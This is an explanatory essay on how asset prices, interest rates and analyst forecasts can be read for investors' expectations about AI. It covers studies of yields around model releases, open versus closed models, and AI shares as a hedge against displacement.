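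The method suited the pandemic because fear had probably raised the risk premium, as the bound requires. An AI rally may lower the premium, in which case the rise in the futures price would overstate the revision to growth. The GDP step would also need changing, because Gormsen and Koijen estimated the 0.22 from periods of below-average dividend growth, and the figure across all periods is only about half as large.

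Thin trading also makes one-day studies harder. In 2020, investors held $802 million of one-year S&P 500 contracts on an average day but less than $10 million of the nine- and ten-year ones. From 2010 to 2017, the gap between buying and selling prices was about 2%. A gap that size has little effect on the weights, which depend on the level of futures prices, but it could easily hide a 1% revision to expected dividends.

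### What analysts' forecasts add

Analysts forecast earnings for single firms as well as for the index, and these forecasts don't include a discount rate. To turn them into dividend news, Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen assume that every future dividend changes by the same percentage as expected earnings three years ahead. They use the three-year forecast because next-year forecasts swing too much with temporary profits and losses, and fewer analysts publish forecasts for years four and five.

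The forecasts also arrive late. The standard database publishes a monthly summary of forecasts from the previous 30 days, and analysts update slowly, so Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen match each month's return with the forecasts published two months later. AI companies can release several important models in that time, and the forecast revision would reflect all of them.

The forecasts are also biased. Analysts' long-term growth forecasts tend to overreact to news, and Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen avoid them partly because in recent years these forecasts have followed current earnings too closely. The three-year forecasts can instead capture too little of AI's expected effect on profits. If investors expect a breakthrough to raise profits mainly after 2040, these forecasts will barely change, and the method will attribute the price gain to a lower equity premium.

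All of these tools have this horizon problem. Inflation-protected bonds cover thirty years, dividend futures cover ten, and the options in the S&P 500 study cover two. In the invented example, 69% of the AI firms' value comes from payments more than ten years away and 32% from payments more than thirty years away. Both percentages would be higher for a company that loses money today and hopes to dominate an industry later. The futures and options in these studies also cover whole indexes, so they do not show what investors expect from AI firms alone.

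### Comparing firms with each other

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by comparing two groups of firms on the same days. If a fall in discount rates lifts both groups equally, subtracting one return from the other removes it. Suppose real yields change by Δy and the market's equity premium by Δπ in every future year, and each group's own premium is β times the market's. Then the difference in returns between groups A and B is

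profit news of A − profit news of B − (durationA − durationB) × Δy − (βA × durationA − βB × durationB) × Δπ.

The last two terms are zero for every change in discount rates only if the two groups have the same duration and the same β. Growth companies usually have a longer duration and a higher β, so a fall in discount rates can look like good news about their profits.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, made such a comparison after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each firm, they measured how much of the employees' work generative AI could affect. They analysed 19,265 tasks and found 14% directly exposed and 22% indirectly exposed, according to a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova. They then formed a portfolio that bought shares of the most exposed firms and bet against those of the least exposed. In the latest version of the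 paper, this portfolio gained 5% in the two weeks after the release. In a March 2024 version, the gain was 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% over ten trading days.

Changes in riskless yields are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the exposed firms' duration was higher by 10, yields would have had to fall by half a percentage point within two weeks to explain it. A change in the equity premium is harder to rule out, and the Federal Reserve also raised interest rates at the end of the two weeks.

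Later evidence on profits makes a cash-flow explanation more convincing. In *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (2025), Dessaint notes that analysts raised earnings forecasts but not sales forecasts for exposed firms, and that these firms posted fewer jobs. This pattern fits an expectation that AI will replace costly labour. In *AI and Finance* (2024), Eisfeldt and Schubert report effects in all industries, so researchers could also compare firms within an industry, where durations probably differ less.

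But the 5% is only a difference between two groups of firms. If ChatGPT raised expected profits at all firms, the 5% excludes the part of the increase that both groups shared, just as the market model does by subtracting the index's return. The measure also concerns firms that could use AI to do their employees' work, so it can't be used to estimate the gains of firms that sell AI.

### From $500 billion to $440 billion

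The abnormal return of the hypothetical AI firms is itself a comparison between those firms and the whole market. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose β is one instead of 1.2 and the abnormal return is still 2.5%. Suppose also that the market has a duration of 20, the AI firms have a duration of 25, and real yields for all future years fell by 0.06 percentage points on the day of the release.

Lower yields then raised the value of the AI firms by 25 × 0.06, or 1.5%, and the market by 20 × 0.06, or 1.2%. Subtracting the market's return removed 1.2 of the 1.5 points. The abnormal return still includes the other 0.3 points, which are worth $60 billion on $20 trillion. That leaves an estimated $440 billion of profit news, if risk premiums did not change.

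The result depends much more on the gap between AI firms' duration and the market's than on the level of either. A duration of 20 is low for the whole market. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen's weights imply more than 50 if a change in yields is permanent, and about 23 if it affects only the thirty years that inflation-protected bonds cover. If AI firms' duration exceeded the market's by 20 instead of 5, discount-rate news would account for $240 billion of the gain. With the original β of 1.2, the benchmark would have subtracted 1.44 points, leaving only $12 billion of discount-rate news.

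Risk premiums could matter more than yields. If the market's equity premium had also fallen by 0.06 points in every future year, another $60 billion would be discount-rate news. A fall of that size in the premium on AI shares alone would account for $300 billion. The direction of the yield change is also an assumption. If the release had instead led investors to expect faster growth and real yields had risen by 0.06 points, the estimate of profit news would be $560 billion.

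## How growth and catastrophe expectations change interest rates

The $440 billion estimate treated the fall in yields and the profit news as unrelated events that happened on the same day. That may be fair for an ordinary product launch, but a technology that speeds up economy-wide growth changes both profits and interest rates, and the interest rate effect can be large enough to lower share prices.

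### Why faster growth raises interest rates

Suppose people consume C this year and expect to consume C(1 + g) next year. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who already consumes a lot, and economists usually assume that its value is proportional to C^(−γ). The number γ measures how fast the value falls. At γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. People are also impatient, and value consumption next year less than the same consumption now, by a rate ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the weight in the Campbell-Shiller identity.)

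Someone who saves a dollar gives up C^(−γ) of value today and receives 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. People adjust their saving until the cost equals the benefit:

C^(−γ) = (1 + r) × [C(1 + g)]^(−γ)/(1 + ρ).

C cancels, which leaves 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ. For small rates this is approximately

r = ρ + γg.

If people expect to be much richer next year, they would rather borrow than save, so the interest rate has to rise until someone is willing to lend. Economists call this link between expected growth and interest rates the Ramsey rule.

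Now take a share in the whole economy, whose dividends grow at the same rate g as consumption. Leaving risk aside, its price is next year's dividend divided by r − g, so

price/dividend = 1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g).

Growth enters once through dividends and once through the discount rate, and γ decides which effect is larger. The table uses ρ = 2%.

| γ | Interest rate at 2% growth | Interest rate at 4% growth | Price/dividend at 2% growth | Price/dividend at 4% growth |
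|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 10% | 25 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 5.2% | 62.5 | 83.3 |

At γ = 2, share prices fall by a third when expected growth doubles, even though investors expect larger dividends in every year after the first. At γ = 0.8 they rise by a third. (The formula stops working when the denominator reaches zero, which at γ = 0.8 happens at 10% growth, so it can't value an economy that grows by 30% a year forever.)

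The same mechanism changes what the AI firms' gain implies about profits. Suppose the release leads investors to expect the whole economy to grow by an extra 0.1 percentage points a year. At γ = 2, the interest rate rises by 0.2 points, which raises the discount rate on AI shares from 8% to 8.2%. If the $500 billion is the firms' entire price change, investors must now expect dividends to grow by about 4.3% a year instead of 4%. With an unchanged discount rate, 4.1% would have been enough, so the same gain in market value now implies three times as large a revision to profit growth.

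The evidence on γ does not settle whether it is above or below one. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) compared real interest rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations in a dataset covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 points, with an average of 0.53. If that average is read as an estimate of γ, γ would be below one and faster growth would raise share prices. But noise in survey forecasts tends to push such estimates towards zero, and changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in interest-rate changes. Chow and colleagues also cite a study of mortgage borrowers whose result corresponds to a γ of 10.

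### Catastrophe and uncertainty

Expectations of human extinction raise interest rates too, because savings are useless to people who won't be alive to spend them. If investors see a 50% chance of extinction within the year and are otherwise indifferent between money now and money later, they will lend only at an interest rate of 100%. For a small yearly probability δ, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg,

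and the price-dividend ratio becomes 1/(ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g). At γ = 2 and 2% growth, a 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the ratio from 25 to 20. A sudden arrival of unlimited abundance would have the same effect as extinction, because money would be worth nothing then either (the stochastic discount factor would be zero).

A catastrophe that people expect to survive usually has the opposite effect. Someone who fears losing half their income wants more savings, and that pushes interest rates down. More generally, if growth is uncertain and its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the rule gains a third term:

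r = ρ + γg − ½γ² × variance of growth.

At γ = 2, growth with a standard deviation of 2% lowers the interest rate by only 0.08 percentage points. A standard deviation of 10% lowers it by 2 points, which cancels the effect of one extra point of expected growth. So news that makes investors both more optimistic and less certain about growth can leave interest rates unchanged, while probably raising the risk premium on shares.

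### Using interest rates to forecast AI

In January 2023, in the online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates are the best market measure of when investors expect transformative AI. They considered aligned AI, which behaves as humans want and raises growth to 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes extinction. Expecting either should raise rates sharply. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

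Chow and colleagues then ran the model with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's yearly chances of transformative AI, which add up to about 45% by 2043, and a 15% chance that the AI would be unaligned. The model predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if investors expected no transformative AI. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. With a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, the predicted rate would have been 13 percentage points higher than without it. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors decisively rejected such short timelines. However, the model could not distinguish expectations of growth from expectations of catastrophe, because raising the chance of unaligned AI from zero to 100% moved the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

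In an appendix to the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it futile to extract the same information from share prices. AI companies can earn high profits only if the AI is aligned, and even then a government might seize the profits or a company might have promised to cap them. The leading developer might not be listed. Growth also raises the discount rate along with profits, so share prices could rise or fall. According to a note in the appendix, repeated in the 2023 paper, faster growth lowers share prices if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above one. This appears to be backwards. The elasticity measures how readily people shift consumption between years when interest rates change, and it equals 1/γ in the Ramsey rule. The derivation shows that prices fall when it is below one, which matches the paper's own example, where an elasticity of 0.1 makes prices fall strongly.

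A reader who had suggested watching chipmakers' shares replied in the comments that Chow and colleagues had shown only that the level of share prices is ambiguous. Chipmakers' share prices relative to those of other companies could still be informative, since investors who expect AI to transform the economy should expect chipmakers to benefit more than most. Chipmakers are also mostly listed and hard for private competitors to displace.

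The earlier numbers support this reply. Suppose the whole market and the chipmakers both have a duration of 25, and expected growth in the economy rises by 0.1 points at γ = 2. The market falls by about 2.5%, because discount rates rise by 0.2 points and dividend growth by only 0.1. If chipmakers' dividend growth rises by 0.3 points, their shares gain 2.5%, or 5% relative to the market. The market's fall alone would look like bad news about AI, but the comparison correctly shows good news for chipmakers. However, chipmakers would also gain 5% relative to the market if investors expected no extra growth and only thought that chipmakers would take a larger share of existing profits. A higher risk of extinction would lower both prices equally, so the comparison would not reveal it.

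Another objection applies to bonds as much as to shares. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' post doubted that bond traders have any probability of transformative AI in mind, in which case prices cannot reflect one. Chow and colleagues defend market efficiency by arguing that too much money is at stake for everyone to overlook transformative AI, since a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of US government debt by about $2 trillion. A second commenter suggested that some investors probably think about AI five or even ten years ahead but almost none try to forecast it over thirty, which seems to me a fair compromise.

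The level of interest rates has also become harder to interpret. In May 2026 the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds reached its highest point since 2007. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts blamed inflation fears, changing expectations about the Federal Reserve, and heavy borrowing by technology companies to build data centres. The Dallas Fed (2026) cites Wall Street estimates that highly rated companies will issue about $300 billion in AI-related bonds for the year, which could add up to an eighth as much interest-rate risk as the Treasury's own bonds. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that such borrowing raises Treasury yields most when investors treat the two kinds of bond as close substitutes, and that many of the companies' bonds have started to trade less like government debt.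 Higher yields could therefore reflect borrowing to build AI, whether or not investors expect it to transform the economy.

### Yields around model releases

Watching how yields change around AI news avoids some of these problems. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US government bonds because their payments are fixed, so a change in their price should reflect only a change in discount rates. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

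Yields fell around these releases, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often had early access.

To check whether the releases coincided with good or bad news about AI progress, Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting website Metaculus, where users predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the first group.

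Two tests check whether these results could be due to chance. The permutation test repeats the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year. The time-shift test keeps the real dates, because laboratories may time their releases in response to each other, and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the p-values, corrected for testing many maturities at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect.

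| Test and window around the release | All 30 releases | Forecast moved earlier (17) | Forecast moved later (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 trading days each side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation, 30 trading days each side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time shift, 15 trading days each side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time shift, 30 trading days each side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

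A third test ranks the releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yields. In the shorter window, yields fell more when the forecast moved further forward, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds. In the longer window, the correlation is weak and could be due to chance. Yields still fall around the 17 releases when Andrews and Farboodi drop any three dates, or control for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

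The main weakness is that many of the release dates are close together. Sixteen of the 30 fall in 2025, so an average trading day that year is within 15 days of about two releases. Separating their overlapping effects in the regression requires assuming that all releases of the same kind move yields by the same amount.

### What the fall in yields could mean

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the decline with a version of the Ramsey rule, using real interest rates that bond prices imply for years 11 to 20. These rates fell by about 0.098 points per release. If growth expectations explain all of the decline, then at γ = 2 investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.098/2, or 0.049 points. If extreme outcomes explain all of it, investors lowered the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered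 rates more for later years than for earlier ones, but Andrews and Farboodi find almost no sign of that.

Both readings imply higher share prices. If the price-dividend ratio starts at 25, lowering the growth forecast by 0.049 percentage points raises the ratio by 1.2%, and lowering the probability of extreme outcomes by 0.098 percentage points raises it by 2.5%. The 2.5% rise matches the AI firms' entire gain, without any change in the profits investors expect if no extreme outcome occurs. But most other shares would also rise, so subtracting the market's return would remove much of the effect.

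Andrews and Farboodi find no clear response in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares, but an effect this small would be hard to detect. If the index's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, its returns over a 61-day window have a standard deviation of almost 8%. Averaging 30 separate windows reduces that to about 1.4%, but the average is noisier if the windows overlap.

The cumulative numbers are implausible if taken literally. They imply that expected growth fell by 1.47 points over 30 releases, most of the 1.8% baseline growth that Chow and colleagues assume. It would also be odd for investors to become more pessimistic about growth mainly when AI progress beats expectations. Three other explanations avoid this conclusion.

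**Unequal gains.** If AI enriches shareholders and makes other people's work less valuable, those people may save more and bid up safe bonds. In Caleb Maresca's model of this kind, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, the riskless rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. The required return on shares therefore rises sharply even as bond yields fall. Suppose that on the day of the invented release the premium rose by 0.12 points while yields fell by 0.06. The discount rate on shares would rise by 0.06 points, and the estimate of profit news would be $560 billion instead of $440 billion.

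Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality and thought it overrated, because asset prices depend mostly on the wealthy, who would get richer and save less. The disagreement is about whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. In some models in their later paper, the person who most wants to save sets that price, and that could well be a worker who expects to lose income to AI.

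In Ricardo Caballero's 2026 model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, wealthy households save a larger fraction of their wealth as they get richer. An AI boom raises share prices, the owners save much of the gain, and the extra saving lowers interest rates. Lower rates support high share prices and further investment in AI. In this case the discount rate on shares does fall, so $440 billion would be the right estimate, and people who buy after the gain should expect lower returns. Because the boom itself would cause part of the price rise, the rise would be weaker evidence about future profits.

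**Safer government debt.** *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Paron and Lustig, 2026) starts from the fact that future budget surpluses back government bonds. When productivity grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, because most spending depends on demographics, inflation or yearly decisions by Congress. Good news about AI therefore makes the debt safer, and investors accept a lower yield. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which Treasuries sell off on bad fiscal news. Congress could weaken the effect of AI growth by using the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

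If this is why yields fell, investors have no reason to discount company profits less. Deducting $60 billion for lower yields would then be a mistake, and the whole $500 billion could reflect news about profits. But Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this explanation in other markets. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around releases. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the releases with good news. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields might have widened, but it did not. However, AI news may also have made the companies safer, which would hide the effect.

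None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise when the Metaculus forecast moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases were not really bad news. Another Metaculus question asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and the average probability rose slightly around both groups of releases, by 0.5 points in the group with later forecasts and 1.3 points in the other.

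### Open-weight and closed models

Nearly all the releases in that sample are closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed models and 23 open-weight models from late 2022 to 2025, with the open-weight models coming from developers such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

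30-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed-model releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open-weight ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. The gap between the two groups is more robust than the rise around open-weight releases, which is not distinguishable from the general trend in some of Björkegren's tests. The average effect across both groups is close to zero, which largely removes the puzzle of a huge cumulative fall in growth expectations.

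Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren finds that performance and country of origin don't explain the difference, and neither does the direction of the Metaculus forecast. The forecast result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main split, although the two samples differ.

The opposite reactions to such similar technology suggest that investors care about who will profit from it. If closed models concentrate gains among a few shareholders, Maresca's and Caballero's mechanisms would both lower yields. Open-weight models would weaken those mechanisms by spreading the gains. Björkegren suggests that open-weight models may also lead many more companies to invest in AI, which would increase demand for loans. The government-debt explanation fits the opposite reactions less well, because an open-weight model that raises productivity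 should also improve the government's budget.

An open-weight release could therefore lower the share prices of listed AI firms in two ways, by raising discount rates and by creating cheaper competition, even if investors expect it to make the economy grow faster. Björkegren's estimates for shares are too imprecise to confirm this. From 2023 to 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences are not statistically significant, and in the full sample Google and Amazon did slightly better around open-weight releases. In the best-known case, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. A fall like that could mean that investors expected less from AI, or that they expected just as much from it but thought Nvidia would get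 less of the profit.

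## Risk premiums, hedging demand and mispricing

The $440 billion estimate assumed that the risk premium on AI shares stayed the same on the day of the release, but a very small fall in the premium would produce the same gain without any change in expected profits. With dividend growth still at 4%, a fall of about 0.09 percentage points in the 8% return that investors require would raise the AI firms' price from 25 to 25.55 times next year's dividends, an increase worth the whole $440 billion.

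Economists have proposed several reasons why the required return might move, as well as reasons why prices might rise without it moving at all.

### Why uncertain growth raises prices

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) argues that technology shares may not have been overpriced at their peak, because uncertainty about a firm's growth rate raises its value. Growth compounds, so growing one percentage point faster than expected adds more to a firm's value than growing one point slower takes away. If investors had been certain that AI firms' dividends would grow by 4% a year, and now saw an even chance of 3% and 5%, the shares would be worth more at the same discount rate, even though the average expected growth rate was still 4%.

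| Expected growth | Price per dollar of next year's dividend | Value of the AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| 4% for certain | $25.00 | $20.0 trillion |
| 3% for certain | $20.00 | $16.0 trillion |
| 5% for certain | $33.33 | $26.7 trillion |
| Even chance of 3% and 5% | $26.67 | $21.3 trillion |

With an even chance of 3% or 5% growth, the average growth rate is still 4%, but the firms are worth $1.3 trillion more than with a certain 4%. An even chance of 3.4% or 4.6% would be enough to explain roughly $440 billion. Investors do expect larger profits in the distant future, since the average dividend after 50 years is 11% higher in the 3%-or-5% case. But anyone who converted the $21.3 trillion valuation into a single growth rate would get 4.25% and conclude that investors had raised their growth forecasts.

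Pástor and Veronesi give a more dramatic example, a share with a discount rate of 20% that costs 50 times next year's dividend. If investors know the dividend growth rate, it must be 18% to justify that price. If they instead consider all growth rates within a range equally likely, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. The top of that range is less than 0.02 percentage points below the discount rate, and the formula gives an infinite price when growth equals the discount rate. The fastest tenth of the growth rates accounts for two-thirds of the share's value.

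Their full model avoids the infinite price by assuming that competition ends a firm's unusual profits at some random date. It can match Nasdaq's peak in March 2000 with a level of uncertainty that they call high but plausible, partly because the same uncertainty also explains the shares' high volatility. They argue that the prices don't prove investors were irrational, without claiming that investors were rational. Uncertainty affects prices most when the equity premium is low, because more of a firm's value then comes from distant profits.

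Uncertainty about a firm usually shrinks as it builds a track record. In *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2002), Pástor and Veronesi predict that a firm's market value will therefore decline relative to its book value as it ages. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the idea to AI and predicts that valuation ratios will fall as the technology's economic significance becomes clearer. In the two-scenario example, proof that growth will be exactly 4% would reduce market value by $1.3 trillion, even though expected average growth would not change.

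### When the risk spreads to the whole economy

Shares in a new technology can also become riskier as the technology succeeds. In the model in Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), most of the economy uses an old technology while a few small firms try out a new one. No one knows how productive the new technology is, but everyone can learn by watching these firms. The whole economy switches permanently if the expected productivity gain is large enough to justify the cost of converting and the remaining risk.

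While the new firms are small, their failure would barely affect anyone's total wealth. Investors can spread that risk over many shares, so they demand little extra return for it. As a switch becomes more likely, the technology's performance starts to matter for everybody's wealth, and diversification no longer helps. The required return rises on all shares, especially those of the new firms.

In the model, good news about productivity pushes up the new firms' share prices at first, but the higher discount rate later outweighs it and pulls them down. The rise and fall looks like a bubble, though investors in the model never expect the fall. Historians see the pattern because they study technologies they know succeeded, whereas investors at the time had to allow for failure.

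Pástor and Veronesi find the pattern twice in US data. Between 1997 and 2002, Nasdaq's beta doubled and its volatility tripled, while volatility on the New York and American exchanges doubled. Share prices reached their low in 2002, and productivity growth then accelerated. In the 1850s, the beta of railway shares rose sharply. These shares fell more than others up to and during 1857, and their beta dropped right afterwards. Railways had recently begun to expand west of the Mississippi, which suggests that large-scale adoption had become almost certain.

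Two episodes are weak evidence, and 1857 was also the year of a financial panic. A boom followed by a crash doesn't distinguish this theory from irrational enthusiasm. *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance* (Quinn, 2016) reports that British bicycle shares rose by over 200% in the 1890s and then lost more than 75%, and notes that researchers have competing explanations for such reversals. The rise in beta is more informative because enthusiasm alone doesn't predict it.

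If AI follows the same path, share prices understate the good news about profits. Suppose the invented release makes economy-wide adoption more likely and so adds 0.05 percentage points to the required return on AI shares. The higher discount rate lowers the shares' value by about $250 billion, so the profit news must be worth $690 billion to produce the same price. The true increase in the required return could be far larger, since *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the rise in the equity premium at about three percentage points.

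### AI shares as insurance

The required return could instead fall if people buy AI shares to protect themselves against AI. Someone who expects to lose income to AI may want shares that would rise at the same time, and may accept a low average return in exchange. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas built a model of this kind in 2012, in which new firms keep displacing existing firms and workers. Investors can't buy shares in innovators who have not yet started a company, so they pay extra for listed growth companies, which offer partial protection.

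*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) replaces this gradual displacement with a sudden event. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explains in the preface that he supplied an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors. He also warns that a proposition about whether households would want to block AI is wrong as written. The share-price results do not depend on that proposition.

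In the model, a singularity occurs with probability p each year. It raises the economy's total consumption by 50%, but the typical household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Much of the gain goes to owners of unlisted AI capital, which the household can't buy. Listed AI firms initially pay 15% of all dividends, and a singularity raises this to 32%. It therefore multiplies their dividends by 3.2 (32/15 × 1.5) and other firms' dividends by only 1.2.

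The value of an extra dollar to the household is proportional to consumption^(−γ), as in the Ramsey rule. Chen sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4), or 3.16, times as much after a singularity. The price-dividend ratio is

price/dividend = A/(1 − A), with A = β(1 + g)^(1 − γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × m × Γ].

Here β is the value of next year's consumption relative to this year's (0.96), g is growth in normal years (2%), and ξ is the chance that a singularity causes extinction. m is the value of 3.16 given earlier, and Γ is the factor by which the firm's dividends grow in a singularity. At p = 1% and ξ = 0, non-AI shares have A = 0.905 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2) = 0.930, and the ratio is 13.3.

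For AI shares, the same formula gives a ratio of 76, which is much too high. The formula assumes that AI dividends would also more than triple in every later singularity, but AI firms would soon be paying most of the economy's dividends and could not increase their share of the total much further. In the table, Chen avoids this error by recalculating the ratio for each stage, which gives 26.5 at the start. Repeating the calculation confirms both this number and the 13.3.

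| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Part of the premium on AI shares reflects faster expected dividend growth, but most of it comes from investors' demand for a hedge against a singularity. If an extra dollar were worth the same to them before and after a singularity, AI shares at p = 1% would cost 1.2 times as much as other shares per dollar of dividends, instead of 2.0 times. If households could buy all forms of AI capital and shared fully in the 50% gain, the ratio would be 1.04. The possibility of extinction lowers the premium because investors would not be alive to benefit from the hedge.

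The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. In a variant where total consumption grows tenfold but the household's own consumption halves, the price of AI shares becomes infinite unless the government taxes the winners and compensates the household. The model also assumes that the household that fears displacement sets share prices. Wealthy investors who would gain from AI have much less reason to pay for insurance, an objection Chow and colleagues also raised about bonds.

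### What AI-exposed shares have earned

An investor who buys insurance should expect to earn less on average. At p = 1%, Chen's numbers imply an expected return of 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on other shares. The gap is wider in years without a singularity, when the expected returns are 5.8% and 9.7%.

The best evidence on actual returns points the other way. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured AI usage with data from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to more than 400 language models. The data cover 380 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, from January 2024 to April 2026. They combined each week's growth in tokens, spending and users into one index. They then estimated how strongly each US share had moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market's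 return, and sorted the shares into five groups by this measure.

In the following week, the group of stocks that had moved most with AI usage earned on average 0.60 percentage points more than the group that had moved least. This average covers 108 weeks and weights companies by size. With equal weights, the gap is 0.29 points and only weakly significant. Controlling for semiconductor stocks when estimating exposure to AI usage lowers the size-weighted gap to 0.35 points, so the rally in chipmakers explains only part of it.

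A weekly gap of 0.60 points compounds to about 37% a year. That seems too much to be compensation for risk alone, so at least part of the gap was probably a surprise. In Chen's model, if investors had raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.5% to 1% over those 108 weeks, AI shares would have gained 71% and other shares 20%, apart from dividends and normal growth. That is a gap of about 0.33 points a week, more than half of what Borri and colleagues measured. The expected return on AI shares would have fallen over the same period, so high past returns can be followed by low ones.

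The timing of the gains only partly supports this explanation. The most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days around releases by leading developers, as one would expect if the releases changed investors' forecasts. But the weekly gap is still 0.34 percentage points when Borri and colleagues exclude the weeks with releases. For this explanation to account for that gap, good news must have kept arriving in other weeks too, or investors must have reacted slowly to it.

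The shares that rise with AI usage also differ from the AI shares in Chen's model. Retailers have the highest average exposure of any industry. If AI adoption mostly makes investors richer, shares that rise with it do badly when investors are poorer, and should earn more on average as compensation. But a singularity could take away people's income, so investors could reasonably demand a premium for the risk that ordinary adoption slows down and still pay extra for protection against a singularity. In earlier models of technology risk that Borri and colleagues discuss, the premium can be positive or negative, depending on whether a new technology mainly draws resources into investment now or promises growth later, and on how people feel about waiting for uncertainty to resolve.

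Measures of expected returns avoid the problem that past returns may reflect luck. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) calculated the discount rates that would justify firms' share prices given their forecast profits. On most of these measures, firms whose managers and analysts discussed AI as an opportunity had lower expected returns. This fits the hedging theory, but it could also reflect the lower returns that growth companies tend to earn. Among S&P 500 companies, however, option prices implied expected returns 0.45 to 0.73 percentage points a month higher for firms that talked about AI most than for those that talked about it least. Shen attributes this to the risk of regulation, which falls mainly on large firms.

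*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) tested displacement fears more directly. It sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by type of AI risk and checked whether exposure to each type predicted returns. Exposure to news about socioeconomic harm did not reliably predict them. But that category combines job losses with energy use and environmental damage, which affect different firms. Ten years of newspaper coverage may also contain little information about an event as rare as Chen's singularity.

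### Probabilities weighted by fear

Hedging demand creates a general problem for anyone who wants to read probabilities off share prices. The price of any asset is the sum, over all possible future states, of

probability of the state × stochastic discount factor in that state × payoff in that state.

Even someone who knew every payoff could work out only the product of the first two terms, not each term separately. Dividing each product by the sum of all of them gives weights that add up to one, which economists call risk-neutral probabilities. Compared with investors' actual beliefs, these weights overstate the chance of states in which people expect to be poor and understate the chance of states in which they expect to be rich.

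The table shows the weight that prices would give to a singularity if every investor believed its yearly probability to be 1%.

| Effect of a singularity on investors' consumption | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 15% |
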